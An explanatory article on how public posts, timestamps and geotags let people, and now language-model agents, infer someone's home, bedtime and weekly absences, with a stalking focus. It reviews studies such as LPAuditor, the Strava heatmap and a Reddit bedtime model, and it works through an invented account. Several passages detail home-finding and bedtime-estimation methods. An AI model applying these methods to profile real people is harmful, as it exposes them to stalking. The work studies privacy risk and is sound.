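# How language models infer private routines from public posts, and the harassment risk

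## What public posts reveal about a person's day

A person's private routine is the regular pattern of when they sleep, work, travel and are at particular places. Others can estimate it from the person's posting trace, which is the public record of their posts, comments, code commits (saved changes to a piece of software) and photographs, with the time of each. Researchers have studied how to do this since the 2000s, at first with location records and the times of posts, and more recently with language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. Some harassment cases in 2025 and 2026 involved AI assistance.

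An invented account, teaspoon_atlas, has about four hundred short posts from one winter. They include a complaint about the Red Line running late, a photograph of an icy lakefront path with a skyline behind it, jokes about coffee, opinions on a television series and a thank-you to a community choir. Few people would hesitate to publish any of these. But the train and the skyline point to Chicago, and the account almost never posts between 05:00 and 12:00 UTC, the standard time in which platforms usually store timestamps. In Chicago in winter, those hours are 11 p.m. to 6 a.m., when the person is very likely asleep. The account also goes quiet on Tuesdays from about 6:30 to 9:30 p.m. Chicago time, and the choir's public page has pictures of its Tuesday rehearsals. A patient reader can therefore infer when the person sleeps, which city they live in and which evening they spend away from home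 each week.

Timestamps alone can show when someone is active, but not where. Inferring their location takes a clue that ties the account to a place. Inferring a routine takes repetition and usually some outside fact as well. One Tuesday without posts isn't evidence of a routine, and even ten could mean that the person stays in to watch a favourite programme. It takes something like a choir's page listing Tuesday rehearsals to show that they are out.

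The inferences also depend on each other. If teaspoon_atlas were in London, the same silent hours would suggest someone who works nights and sleeps until noon, and you couldn't tell from the post times alone which city was right. The place clues are ambiguous too. Cleveland also has a Red Line and a lakefront, and its clock is only an hour ahead of Chicago's, so only the skyline points to Chicago rather than Cleveland.

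### Kinds of evidence

Timestamps are the easiest evidence to collect and count. *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (2026), a study of propaganda accounts, summarises each account by the share of its posts in each of the 24 UTC hours. It then totals the shares for three windows: 06:00 to 15:00 UTC, which it labels Moscow working hours (09:00 to 18:00 local time); 00:00 to 05:00, for the night; and 15:00 to 20:00, for the evening. It also compares weekday and weekend posting. The same arithmetic can be applied to anyone's posts, and researchers have used the times of ordinary people's posts to estimate their bedtimes. But the study's labels depend on assuming a time zone in advance, and a gap in posting does not show what a person was doing, since some people schedule their posts and some have jobs that keep them off their phones.

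A geotag, the coordinates or place name on a post or photograph, directly gives a location for one moment. Some platforms also display a region that they derive from the user's internet address. Most place clues are less direct. In *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) list a screenshot of a delayed delivery that shows a small part of a map, a favourite snack shop, a work badge, and a station that keeps appearing on the way home. They caution that a photograph of a campus gate does not prove that someone is a student there, and that a train ticket does not show where its holder lives.

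To measure how clues add up, Peng and colleagues built a test set of 50 invented users with ten posts each. Each user has a hidden profile of up to 28 attributes, including home address and daily routine, and the posts reveal 781 attributes in total. Of these, 8.0% are stated outright in a post, 28.6% can be inferred from a single post, and 63.4% can be inferred only by combining several posts. The last figure does not measure how often this happens to real people, because the researchers decided in advance which facts the posts would leak and how. They modeled these leaks on patterns in 318 real accounts on Instagram and the Chinese network Rednote, but chose those accounts because they were rich in everyday detail.

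The same work offers a way to score how much a reader has learned, since "Chicago" and a street address are both correct answers to where someone lives but differ in detail. Each leaked attribute gets a sensitivity *s* from 1 to 5, and each guess gets a score *g* from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right at the finest level of detail). The exposure score is Σ(*g* × *s*) / Σ*s*. Suppose the home address of teaspoon_atlas has a sensitivity of 4 and the weekly routine 3, and naming the right city earns a *g* of 0.5. A reader who knows the city and the whole routine then scores (0.5 × 4 + 1 × 3) / 7, or about 0.71. A plain count of correct attributes would give that reader full marks, even without the street address.

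Some of the evidence about a person's day comes from what other people post. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated profiling, describes universities, employers and community groups as unwitting enablers. A university newsletter announces its scholarship winners, for example, and the page stays online for years. A relative's birthday album or an employer's staff page can expose someone in the same way. The owner of teaspoon_atlas can delete the thank-you to the choir but has no control over the choir's photographs.

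### Facts about a person, and the person's name

Everything in the example so far is attribute inference, which means working out a fact about a person that they did not state. Nobody has found out who runs the account. That would be deanonymization, which means linking a pseudonymous account or record to a named person or to another account. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) break it into two steps in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. An attacker first builds a profile from the anonymous posts and then matches the profile to a known identity. Deanonymization of this kind therefore includes attribute inference, but an attacker can infer attributes without identifying the person.

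A stalker does not need to deanonymize an account when the target posts under their own name or a pseudonym the stalker knows. An ex-partner, for example, knows the target's name and face, often knows the address, and may have followed the account for years. But the ex-partner may not know the target's current routine, such as which evenings the flat is empty and when the target walks home alone. Lermen and colleagues describe a different case, in which the stalker knows the person and needs deanonymization to find their hidden account.

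Most stalking victims know their stalker. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics found that 69% of victims in 2016 knew the offender in some capacity, and the share for 2019 was 67%, according to the bureau's summary reprinted in Crime in America's *Everything You Wanted To Know About Stalking*. Among women who had ever been stalked, 43.4% named a current or former partner, 40.6% an acquaintance and 18.7% a stranger, according to the National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey's *2016/2017 Report on Stalking*. These surveys cover all kinds of stalking and do not measure how many offenders studied their victims' posts. They do suggest that research on unmasking anonymous accounts, though valuable, leaves out much of the danger to people whose stalkers already know who they are.

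Studies of matching report their results as precision and recall. Precision is the share of proposed matches that are right, and recall is the share of all true matches that the method finds. Suppose a program examines 100 pseudonymous accounts, each with a true counterpart in a list of named people. It proposes matches for only 60 of them and gets 54 right. Its precision is 54/60, or 90%, and its recall is 54/100, or 54%. An attacker who requires more confidence before guessing will usually get higher precision and lower recall.

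Precision also depends on whose accounts are in the set, as Lermen and colleagues point out. If the set gains 900 accounts whose owners are not on the list, and the program wrongly names 5% of them, it makes 45 more mistakes. Recall is still 54%, but precision drops to 54 out of 105, or about 51%, and most of the people wrongly named have no connection with the accounts in question.

### What language models change

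*Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) describes a language model as a system that estimates how likely a sequence of words is by predicting the next or missing token, which is a word or a piece of one. After training on enormous amounts of text, a model can answer questions about new passages, and many models can now read images too. An agent is a language model that uses tools such as web search and code over many steps to reach a goal. Given teaspoon_atlas's posts, a language model can suggest Chicago as the account holder's location, and an agent can then look up the choir's rehearsal calendar.

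Older methods needed structured data, such as a column of timestamps or a table of film ratings. They couldn't use written complaints about trains, so a human investigator had to read those. Lermen and colleagues think language models mostly pick up the same signals as a skilled investigator, but at lower cost. Their agent cost between one and four dollars for each profile it tried to identify. Chen and colleagues put the cost of a dossier, a report on one person assembled from many sources, at under three dollars.

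### Practical obscurity

The effort needed to collect public facts about people used to protect much of their privacy. This protection is called practical obscurity, a phrase that gained its legal standing from the U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS correspondent and a press organisation had asked the FBI for the criminal record summary, or "rap sheet", of Charles Medico, whose family's company had alleged ties to organised crime. They wanted only matters of public record, and they argued that people have little privacy interest in a list of events that courts and police have already disclosed.

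The Court disagreed, seeing a "vast difference" between records scattered through courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". It held that a compilation can affect privacy in a way that "outstrips the combined power of the bits of information contained within". The ruling is narrow. It interprets one exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which governs what federal agencies release, and it puts no duty on strangers searching online. The reasoning applies more widely, since a dossier built from four hundred posts is also a compilation of things that anybody could have read.

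Hartzog and Stutzman (2013) call online information obscure if it lacks one or more of four things: search visibility, unprotected access, identification and clarity. The account teaspoon_atlas has the first two, because any search engine can find it and any visitor can open it. It lacks identification because it uses a pseudonym, and it lacks clarity because a stranger would not know what the choir has to do with Tuesday's silence. Language models are good at inferring this kind of missing identity and context.

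A 2013 essay from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) conceded that competent and determined searchers can always find obscure information, though the effort deters less committed ones. Hartzog and Selinger (2026), in *On the Right to Obscurity*, similarly define information as obscure when it is hard "for some people" to obtain or interpret correctly, and they want the law to protect obscurity as a right. Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users online. That may be too strong for careful users, because many of the accounts in their tests belonged to people who had openly linked them to their real names, which the researchers then removed. The researchers themselves say that such accounts are probably easier to identify than most.

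### Contextual integrity

Obscurity explains why scattered facts were safe in practice, but not what, if anything, is wrong with gathering them. The most influential answer is contextual integrity, the view that privacy is breached when information leaves the setting whose norms governed it. Nissenbaum (2004) used this view in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to argue that surveillance can violate privacy even in public places, where everyone is in plain sight.

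*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes any flow of information by five parameters: its subject, its sender, its recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or with consent. A flow respects privacy when all five fit the legitimate norms of its context. A patient who describes symptoms to a doctor loses no privacy, because the doctor ought to know them. By the same reasoning, ten people who each glimpse a shopper's trolley on a different day differ from one party that records it every time, even if the groceries are identical.

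The choir's photographs fit this scheme. The choir shows its supporters who sang, to advertise itself. When an ex-partner uses the same pictures to learn that a flat is empty on Tuesdays, the recipient, the terms and the type of information have all changed. The pictures were shared to show someone's hobby, and they now reveal when that person's home is empty. Nissenbaum stresses this change in the type of information. Businesses that analyse personal data tend to assume that they may freely use whatever they infer from freely available facts, and they appeal to free speech and the right to reason about what they hold. Nissenbaum replies that an inferred fact falls under the norms for facts of its own kind, and that to think otherwise is to "confuse what is possible with what is morally defensible". For example, if heart disease is a confidential matter between patient and doctor, a company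 that deduces it from step counts and body weight is still bound by those norms.

Contextual integrity is hard to apply. Existing norms can be unjust and some new information flows do good, so Nissenbaum gives existing norms only the benefit of the doubt, then weighs interests, ethical values and the purposes of the setting. Reasonable people will weigh these differently. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique, acknowledges that it may now be the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that research on language models often borrows the theory's vocabulary but neglects its principles. Part of the difficulty is practical, because a language model asked to summarise someone's posts has the posts but usually no reliable information about who is asking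 or why.

Public opinion is also unsettled. Chen and colleagues surveyed 60 people, who rated profiles pieced together from several sources as more invasive than inferences from a single source. Their answers on whether looking into public information invades privacy at all ranged from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion". The survey was small, but it seems to reflect a familiar ambivalence, in which people object to the profile but are unsure whether anyone did anything wrong in compiling it.

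### One target or thousands

Someone gathering public posts may be looking for one particular person or for anybody. Someone who pursues a single person has a motive, often has prior knowledge, and can take their time, since four hundred posts can be read in an afternoon. Someone who profiles thousands of people, for example to find likely fraud victims, cares about the cost per person and will readily skip difficult cases and accept a fair number of mistakes.

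A rate limit, which caps how many requests a user or program may make to a service in a given time, hinders the profiler far more than the stalker. If a platform lets each visitor load 100 posts a minute, the stalker can load all 400 of teaspoon_atlas's posts in four minutes without noticing the limit. A profiler who wants 10,000 accounts of the same size needs four million posts, which would take nearly 28 days or require many fake visitors that the platform might detect.

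Some defences work better against one kind of observer than another. If a choir stops publishing its rehearsal pictures, a mass profiler loses one record among thousands, while an ex-partner may lose the only evidence of where a member spends Tuesday evenings. A pseudonym forces a profiler who needs real names to match the account to a person, which takes extra work and introduces errors, but it does nothing against an ex-partner who already follows the account.

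## 2007 to 2019: finding homes and absences from location data

*Inference Attacks on Location Tracks* (Krumm, 2007) was the first thorough test of whether location records expose people's homes. Its data came from GPS receivers that 172 drivers, all Microsoft employees or their relatives, kept on their dashboards for at least two weeks, and none of it had been posted publicly. The drivers took part for a 1 in 100 chance of winning a $200 music player, and only 13 of the 62 participants Krumm asked about sharing the data outside the company refused. Krumm then set the names aside and tried to infer each driver's home from the track, and the driver's name from the home.

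The most accurate of the four methods found the car's last stop before 3 a.m. each day and took the median latitude and median longitude of those stops as the driver's home. Two nights at a friend's house hardly change the median if the driver spent the other twelve at home. Half the estimates fell within 60.7 metres of the true home. Two simpler methods, which chose either the place where the car spent the most time or the largest cluster of stops, were almost as accurate.

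Identifying the drivers by name was much harder. The programs found the right street address for at most 22 of the 172 drivers (12.8%), and an online phone directory gave the right name for only eight or nine (about 5%). The directory was a large part of the problem. When Krumm looked up the drivers' true addresses, it listed only 33% of them there, so even a program that found every home correctly would have named only a third of the drivers. Another 13% lived in buildings with several units, where a parked car doesn't show which flat is the driver's. These obstacles matter much less to someone looking for one person they know, since they can go to the street and look.

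Krumm also measured how much the data would have to change to hide the homes. No method found a correct address once he had deleted every point within about two kilometres of home, or had rounded every position to a grid with five-kilometre spacing. The distances would differ in a denser city, but they are large enough to spoil many of the uses people have for recorded journeys.

### Empty homes in 2010

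By 2010 many people were publishing their locations themselves. Foursquare, a location-sharing service, let its more than 150,000 users "check in" at bars, offices and other places, and some posted these check-ins to their public Twitter accounts. In February three Dutch developers collected such tweets on a website called Please Rob Me, under the heading "Recent Empty Homes". They built the basic site in four hours, according to Police Professional's *Website reveals dangers of social networks*. Fletcher, in *Please Rob Me*, called the site "simply a dressed-up page of Twitter search results".

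The site served as a warning but was a poor tool for burglars. It listed people's usernames, where they had gone and how long ago they had "left home", but, as Lawrence Journal-World's *Site asks social networkers to rethink revelations* pointed out, not their home addresses. A check-in at a bar also doesn't show whether a flatmate is at home, and people seldom checked in again when they got back. The danger was greater for people who had also checked in at home, or whose friends had checked in there, because those check-ins revealed the address. Fletcher still thought oversharing was unlikely to get anyone robbed.

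*Cybercasing the Joint*, a paper by Friedland and Sommer from the same year, is about people who often didn't know they were revealing their location, unlike those on Please Rob Me, who had chosen to announce it. Apple's iPhone 3G wrote coordinates into every photograph and video unless the owner switched this off. When the researchers photographed a bicycle in front of a garage, as if to sell it, the coordinates in the file were accurate to about a metre. They also found that a television host's Twitter pictures, taken at home, at the studio and on dog walks, still contained their coordinates, which anyone could read with a free browser add-on.

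Only a small share of uploads had such data. Friedland and Sommer found exact locations on 4.3% of the 158 million pictures uploaded to Flickr in the first four months of 2010, about 3% of YouTube videos and 1.3% of the photographs in a sample of Craigslist advertisements. At a hacker conference that July, Ben Jackson reported coordinates in 65,000 of 2.5 million photographs linked from Twitter (2.6%), according to the blog post *Why location privacy matters* (2010). These small shares still represented many people, and some of the Craigslist sellers had photographed diamonds at home and listed the hours to call.

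To test whether anyone could find empty homes this way, Friedland and Sommer started with 1,000 videos from around Berkeley, California, and collected about 50,000 by the same users. Of these, 106 came from more than 1,000 miles away and had been uploaded that same week. About a dozen had promising titles, and the researchers looked closely at one, posted by a man on a Caribbean beach. His earlier videos suggested that he lived with his children near Albany, California. The coordinates did not identify one specific house, but his profile gave his real name. The search used a 204-line program and took about 15 minutes. Because it produced only one likely hit, and the researchers did not check that the house was empty, the experiment shows that such a search was possible, but not how often it would succeed.

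### Unique but not named

In 2013, de Montjoye and colleagues published what is probably the most quoted result in this field, though people often misread it. They studied 15 months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people. *Please Forget Where I Was Last Summer* (Drakonakis, Ilia and colleagues, 2019) reports their finding that four approximate points in space and time were enough to single out 95% of those people.

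In records of this kind, each line has a user number, an hour and the antenna that handled the call or message. One point is therefore something like "near this antenna between 7 and 8 p.m. on 3 March". To measure uniqueness, researchers take *p* points at random from one person's record and check whether anyone else's record contains all of them. The share of people with no such double is called unicity:

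ε*ₚ* = (people whose *p* points fit nobody else) / (all people in the dataset)

De Montjoye and colleagues found that four points, each a place and a time, singled out about 95% of people. This share, called unicity, falls slowly as a dataset grows, since more people might match. A 2021 follow-up, *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, used three months of records from a million people. Three points singled out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000. In the full million, three points singled out 93% and two points only 69%. Unicity also varies from place to place. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points singled out nearly 75% of people in Shenzhen, China, where many phone users made few calls.

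None of these figures measures the share of people who were actually named. Suppose someone had a phone company's records for Chicago and wanted to find teaspoon_atlas. The Tuesday rehearsal gives one point, but the whole choir shares it. Adding a Saturday photograph of the lakefront path, a complaint from a delayed train and a mention of a coffee shop on a particular morning might narrow the candidates to a single record. That record would show roughly where the phone is at night, but it would have a user number instead of a name.

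Even this assumes more than the researchers measured. They drew their four points from the phone records, so the points were always correct and the person was always in the dataset. A post written an hour after the train ride gives the wrong point, and if teaspoon_atlas uses another phone company, the one record that fits belongs to someone else. *openPDS*, a 2014 paper on protecting such data, calls people in these datasets only "potentially re-identifiable". *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* instead presents the result as a way to "de-identify users with an accuracy of 95%", using "de-identify" to mean "identify".

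A unique location record identifies a person when another source links the same places to a name. Employers, for example, know where their staff live and work. Golle and Partridge, in *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, calculated how many US workers share both a home area and a work area. If each area is a census block, the smallest census unit, the median is one, so the typical worker shares the pair with nobody. The median is 21 for the larger census tracts and 34,980 for counties. An ex-partner who got hold of phone records would not need another source, because they already know the name and can supply the four points from memory. The matching record would then show them the rest of the routine.

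### Homes and workplaces from tweets

Few stalkers can get a phone company's records, but for years anyone could collect geotagged tweets. Drakonakis and colleagues gathered the timelines of 290,162 US Twitter users from late 2016 and found that 30% had posted at least one tweet with precise coordinates. They then built a program, LPAuditor, to find the users' homes and workplaces using only the tweets' coordinates and times.

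The program first grouped tweets by postal address, then merged neighbouring groups because GPS readings drift and people also tweet from the garden or while walking to the door. It used the coordinates to find the time zone, which could not be determined from teaspoon_atlas's timestamps alone, and converted every time to local time. To find the home, it took the five places with tweets on the most weekends and chose the one whose tweets covered the widest range of hours. People tweet from home early and late, while their tweets from a gym or an office tend to fall within fixed hours. To find the workplace, it looked for a place where the user tweeted during a regular block of hours over many weeks, and it worked out that block separately for each user so that it could handle night shifts.

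To check the answers, two researchers spent more than six weeks reading tweets for remarks such as "I'm home" and "my boss just said". LPAuditor found the right home for 92.5% of the 2,047 users whose homes they had established this way. It found the right workplace for 55.6%, a figure that covers only the 390 users whose workplaces they could establish. The researchers also ran older rules on the same tweets, among them Krumm's last stop of the day:

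| Rule for finding the home | Right, users with the most geotagged tweets | Right, users with 10 to 250 geotagged tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Place with the most tweets | 72.3% | 67.8% |
| Last place before 3 a.m. (Krumm) | 73.3% | 64.8% |
| LPAuditor without merging neighbouring groups | 73.7% | 69.3% |
| LPAuditor | 92.2% | 92.9% |

The table suggests that finding a home from such data is not very hard. Picking the place with the most tweets identified the home about 70% of the time. Nearly all of LPAuditor's advantage came from merging neighbouring groups.

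LPAuditor's accuracy for Twitter users in general is less certain. The test users had all written about being at home, so they may have been less guarded than others. Drakonakis and colleagues tried to allow for this by checking the results for 100 users from outside the test group. They confirmed 89 of the homes and could not tell whether the other 11 were right. For workplaces, 45 were right, 30 were wrong and 25 were unclear. The program also can't find the home of someone who never geotags a tweet there. Using a pseudonym gave little protection, since LPAuditor found the homes of 171 of the 183 test users who did not give a surname. Many of the tweets were more than a year old when the researchers collected them, and some people had presumably moved.

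Coordinates also revealed details that users left out of their posts. One user complained about blood tests without saying where they took place, and the coordinates pointed to a rehabilitation centre.

### The Strava heatmap

In November 2017, the fitness company Strava published a world map that combined about two years of its users' runs and rides without naming anyone. In January 2018, Nathan Ruser, a 20-year-old Australian student, zoomed in on Syria to see whether the map showed American soldiers. "It sort of lit up like a Christmas tree," Ruser told Sly (2018), in *US soldiers revealing sensitive information by jogging*. In places where almost nobody else used a fitness tracker, the bright lines showed the outlines of bases, probable patrol routes and the roads where soldiers jogged. The security analyst Tobias Schneider told Sly that the map showed "a pattern of life". Many of the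 bases were already public knowledge, but the movements in and around them mostly weren't.

The heatmap exposed groups more than individuals, because it gave no times of day and could not show which soldier ran where. Strava's separate pages for single workouts were a more direct danger to individuals. Wired reported that the researcher Paul Dietrich claimed to have used public data from Strava's website to follow one French soldier from a deployment abroad to his home.

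Strava already let users hide their activity within a zone around a chosen address. In *Analysis of Privacy Protections in Fitness Tracking Social Networks*, Hassan, Hussain and Bates (2018) studied such zones using 21 million public posts by 3 million users of a popular fitness service. Of these users, 16.5% had set up a zone. For the moderately active users among them, an attacker could work out the hidden location from the visible activity in 95.1% of cases. Krumm had warned in 2007 that removing the data within a simple circle around a home could reveal the circle's centre. The companies concerned adopted the countermeasures that Hassan and colleagues proposed.

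Strava's chief executive, James Quarles, said that the company had not expected the heatmap to contain sensitive data because users shared their data voluntarily, according to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Engadget's *Strava simplified how to opt out of its heat map data collection* (2018) reported that Strava had moved the opt-out switch to the first page of its privacy settings. In March the company limited street-level detail to registered users, hid little-used paths until several people had recorded activity there, and began refreshing the map monthly to remove data that users had made private. CNNMoney's *Strava tweaks map settings that inadvertently displayed military sites* (2018) objected that anyone could register and that a base with several joggers would still appear. That August the Pentagon banned its personnel from using geolocation features in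 operational areas, according to a news report on the Joint Chiefs of Staff website (2018).

The heatmap still included users by default and could still expose some users' homes. In *Heat Marks the Spot*, Childs, Nolting and Das (2023) compared it with voter records in Arkansas, Ohio and North Carolina. They estimated a 37.5% chance that the map marked a spot within 100 metres of the home of a user with an average number of recorded activities. Someone looking for that user might still have to visit many marked spots in the same town. The researchers inspected 20 of the matches and found that three were false, one because the runner was a neighbour.

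### What the attacks needed, and what platforms changed

Almost all of these methods needed timestamped coordinates in a fixed format and a program to process them. Krumm and de Montjoye also needed bulk records that were not public. It was easier for someone interested in only one person, as they could read the television host's coordinates one picture at a time. Without coordinates, the programs of the period could do very little, and a human had to read the posts, as Drakonakis and colleagues did for six weeks.

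Whether a photograph's location became public therefore depended heavily on a website's defaults. Flickr published the location only if the photograph's owner opted in, and Friedland and Sommer suspected that this was why the share of its photographs that were geotagged had fallen from 9.3% in 2006 to 4.3%. Many large websites removed coordinates by accident, because their software discarded the hidden data when it resized a photograph.

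Until April 2015, Twitter's apps attached exact GPS coordinates to tweets even when a user had chosen to show only a city. The app and website did not show the coordinates, but anyone could get them through Twitter's API. New versions of the apps then made users opt in to exact coordinates for each tweet, and the share of tweets that included them fell from 25% to 1.35%. When Drakonakis and colleagues ran LPAuditor only on tweets posted four weeks or more after the change, it found 130 homes instead of 1,895.

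The change did not apply to older tweets, whose coordinates were still available when the researchers published in 2019. Users could delete them, but Twitter warned that copies might remain elsewhere. People also kept labelling new tweets with a city, a park or a café. Such a label is weaker evidence than coordinates, because a tweet labelled with a café may be about the café rather than sent from it. Telling the difference requires interpreting the tweet's words. LPAuditor could do this only by matching them against lists of keywords, and language models would later interpret them far better.

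## 2010 to 2023: estimating bedtimes from the times of posts

The times of public posts show when people were awake, even if they never share a location. In March 2010, the month after Please Rob Me appeared, Writers Write's *Sleeping Time Tells You When Twitterers Sleep* (2010) described a web app that used these times to estimate sleep schedules. Visitors could type in the name of any public Twitter account to see its owner's schedule. The app estimated that Martha Stewart, the American television host, slept about six hours a night and got up early.

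Agarwal's app estimated when a Twitter user slept by finding the hours with the fewest posts among the account's last 1,000 tweets, according to *Know the Sleeping Time of anyone on Twitter*. By the time a second version came out, visitors had used the app to generate sleep schedules for more than 500,000 Twitter users. Agarwal expected the new version to be more accurate but did not compare its estimates with anyone's actual sleep.

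Someone who tweets 50 times a day posts a thousand tweets in under three weeks, while someone who tweets once a day takes almost three years and may change jobs in that time. Every account is quietest at some hours, even one that a company's staff run in shifts. Writers Write warned that the app might work less well now that people could schedule tweets in advance.

### Quiet hours as a sign of sleep

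Researchers soon wanted the same information, because asking people about their sleep is slow and their answers are unreliable. Chen, Seo and colleagues (2018), in *Framework for estimating sleep timing from digital footprints*, looked for pairs of tweets on either side of the nightly drop in activity, one from before bedtime and one from after waking. They took the midpoint of each pair and then the median of all the midpoints. If someone's last tweet is at 11:30 p.m. and the next is at 7:30 a.m., the midpoint is 3:30 a.m. This estimate is still right if the person stops tweeting an hour before bed and starts again an hour after waking, but it doesn't show when they went to bed or how long they slept. The method picked up differences between users in different countries, though the researchers said it still needed validation.

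The largest study of this kind, *Geographically Resolved Rhythms in Twitter Use Reveal Social Pressures* by Leypunskiy, Shah and colleagues, describes counties rather than individuals. It counted, in 15-minute intervals, the geotagged tweets that about 246,000 users in more than 1,500 US counties posted in 2012 and 2013. In counties with long nightly lulls, more people tended to report in conventional surveys that they slept enough, which is some evidence that the lulls reflect sleep.

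The lull in posting came about 75 minutes later at weekends on average, according to PBS's *Scientists Track “Social Jet Lag” Sleeping Habits With Twitter Data*. The gap was smallest in June or July in most counties. This change mostly followed school holidays, when parents and children could sleep later on weekdays, although the researchers had expected to find an effect of daylight. Posting times can therefore reflect work and school schedules as well as sleep. If the lull in one person's posts came later on Fridays and Saturdays, it would suggest which mornings they have to get up.

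The same kind of data probably would not work as well now. The University of Chicago team collected its data when Twitter's apps shared locations by default and people tweeted about the small events of their day. UChicago Medicine's *Twitter use influenced by social schedules, not changing seasons and daylight* acknowledges that Twitter has since become more of a news feed and may no longer be the best guide to sleep.

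Till Roenneberg, a sleep researcher in Munich, tried the approach on one person in 2017. Donald Trump had claimed to sleep four hours a night, and Roenneberg analysed 12,000 tweets from the president's account to estimate the real figure, as Murugesu (2017), in *What Donald Trump’s tweets reveal about his sleeping patterns*, reported. The difficulty was that several people used the account. Roenneberg separated them by device:

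- Tweets from desktop computers followed office hours, so they probably came from staff.
- Tweets from an iPhone showed no seasonal pattern, which Roenneberg took to mean that several people were using it.
- Tweets from an Android phone clustered in the early morning and late evening, and their timing shifted with sunrise and sunset through the year. Roenneberg concluded that one person, Trump, was sending them.

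Nearly 70% of the Android phone's quiet times fell between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Allowing 15 minutes for falling asleep and 15 for waking up, Roenneberg estimated about six and a half hours of sleep. Nobody could check this estimate against Trump's actual sleep. After Trump switched to an iPhone in March 2017, it was harder to tell the president's tweets from the staff's. Two other researchers, Almond and Du, still used the 11,000 tweets posted since the inauguration to estimate Trump's bedtimes, and found more activity between 11 p.m. and 2 a.m. than in 2017, according to The Next Web (2020).

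Some methods fix the length of the estimated sleep period in advance. *YeeZzzy does it* (2025), a study of 1,868 tweets by the musician Kanye West, looked for the five consecutive hours with the least activity, a measure taken from research with wrist-worn activity trackers. The researchers converted each timestamp from UTC to local time and slid a five-hour window around the clock. The quietest window was 11 p.m. to 4 a.m. Because the window is always five hours long, this method can suggest when a person sleeps but not for how long.

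### A model of bedtimes on Reddit

In *Estimation of Bedtimes of Reddit Users*, Meyerson, Fineberg and colleagues (2023) compared the estimated bedtimes of 159 people with what each person said about their own bedtime, which none of the studies above did. They first advertised a survey on Reddit, but too few people took part. They then searched for discussions in which Reddit users had asked each other when they went to bed, and read 5,357 replies. The replies gave usable bedtimes for 2,126 users, but the researchers knew the time zones of only 128.

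The researchers required at least 250 posts from each person and excluded anyone whose bedtime was more than two standard deviations from the average. Of the 159 people who remained, 42 came from the survey and 117 from the public discussions. About half lived in the United States. The group's average reported bedtime was 11:47 p.m., and its members had written 2.18 million posts in total.

For each person, the researchers divided the day into 96 quarter-hours and calculated the percentage of posts in each. They then lined up these profiles so that zero on the horizontal axis was each person's own bedtime, and combined them. Without this step, the quiet hours of early and late sleepers would have blurred together. The combined curve was roughly flat during the day and dipped at night, so they modelled it as a flat line joined to a parabola:

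*r*(*x*) = *ax*² + *bx* + *c*, when *x* is between *S* and *E*

*r*(*x*) = *d*, at all other times

Here *x* is the number of hours after bedtime and *r* is the share of posts in a quarter-hour. The dip starts at *S* and ends at *E*. The other values determine *d*, because the 96 shares must add up to 1.

To fit the model, a program tried every valid combination of *S* and *E* in 15-minute steps. For each combination, it found the best parabola, calculated *d*, and measured the average squared difference between the model and the observed shares. It kept the combination with the smallest difference. In the best fit, the dip starts at *x* = −0.75 and follows the curve 0.000412*x*² − 0.00381*x* + 0.0106. Outside the dip, each quarter-hour gets 1.42% of the posts.

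Posting therefore starts to fall 45 minutes before bedtime, reaches its lowest point 4.75 hours after bedtime, at 87% below the daytime rate, and is back to normal 10.25 hours after bedtime. The dip lasts about 11 hours, much longer than most people sleep, and still contains roughly a quarter of all posts. Both are expected in an average over many nights, since people go to bed and get up at different times. The model's correlation with the combined curve is above 0.99, but combining 159 people smooths out most of the irregularities that make one person hard to predict.

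To estimate one person's bedtime, the researchers made 96 copies of the curve, each with bedtime at a different quarter-hour, and chose the copy that best matched the person's profile. They measured the match with Spearman correlation, which ranks the quarter-hours from quietest to busiest and ignores how large the differences are. One night of heavy posting at 2 a.m. therefore has less influence than it would in a comparison of the raw numbers.

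### A worked example

Suppose that teaspoon_atlas's posts begin to thin out at 04:15 UTC and are rarest at about 09:45. The best match is the curve with a bedtime of 05:00 UTC, because 04:15 is 45 minutes before it and 09:45 is four and three-quarter hours after it. What that means on a local clock depends on where the account holder lives:

| City, in winter | Offset from UTC | Estimated bedtime | Quietest time |
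|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0 | 5:00 a.m. | 9:45 a.m. |
| Cleveland | −5 | Midnight | 4:45 a.m. |
| Chicago | −6 | 11:00 p.m. | 3:45 a.m. |
| Los Angeles | −8 | 9:00 p.m. | 1:45 a.m. |

A sleep researcher needs the poster's time zone because a 9 p.m. bedtime and a 5 a.m. bedtime reflect very different habits. Someone who only wants to know when teaspoon_atlas will be offline doesn't need it, because the estimated bedtime is 05:00 UTC in every row of the table and they can convert that to their own local time.

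Clock changes complicate this a little. Chicago is only five hours behind UTC in summer, so the same 11 p.m. bedtime appears as 04:00 UTC. A year of posts left in UTC mixes two curves an hour apart and makes the start of the dip less distinct.

The estimate also describes an average night. Meyerson and colleagues point out that someone who stops posting on a particular evening may be awake and doing something else.

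### How accurate the estimates are

The estimated bedtime was within one hour of the reported one for 90 of the 159 users (56.6%), and within two hours for 128 (80.5%). The correlation between estimated and reported bedtimes was 0.61.

To check that the model did not work only for the people it was fitted to, the researchers repeatedly fitted it to two-thirds of them and tested it on the rest. The median correlation in the 30 tests was 0.62, so the model worked equally well on people it had not been fitted to. A random forest, a general machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, reached only 0.47. But a random forest usually needs many examples, and this one had to learn to interpret 96 numbers from 159 people.

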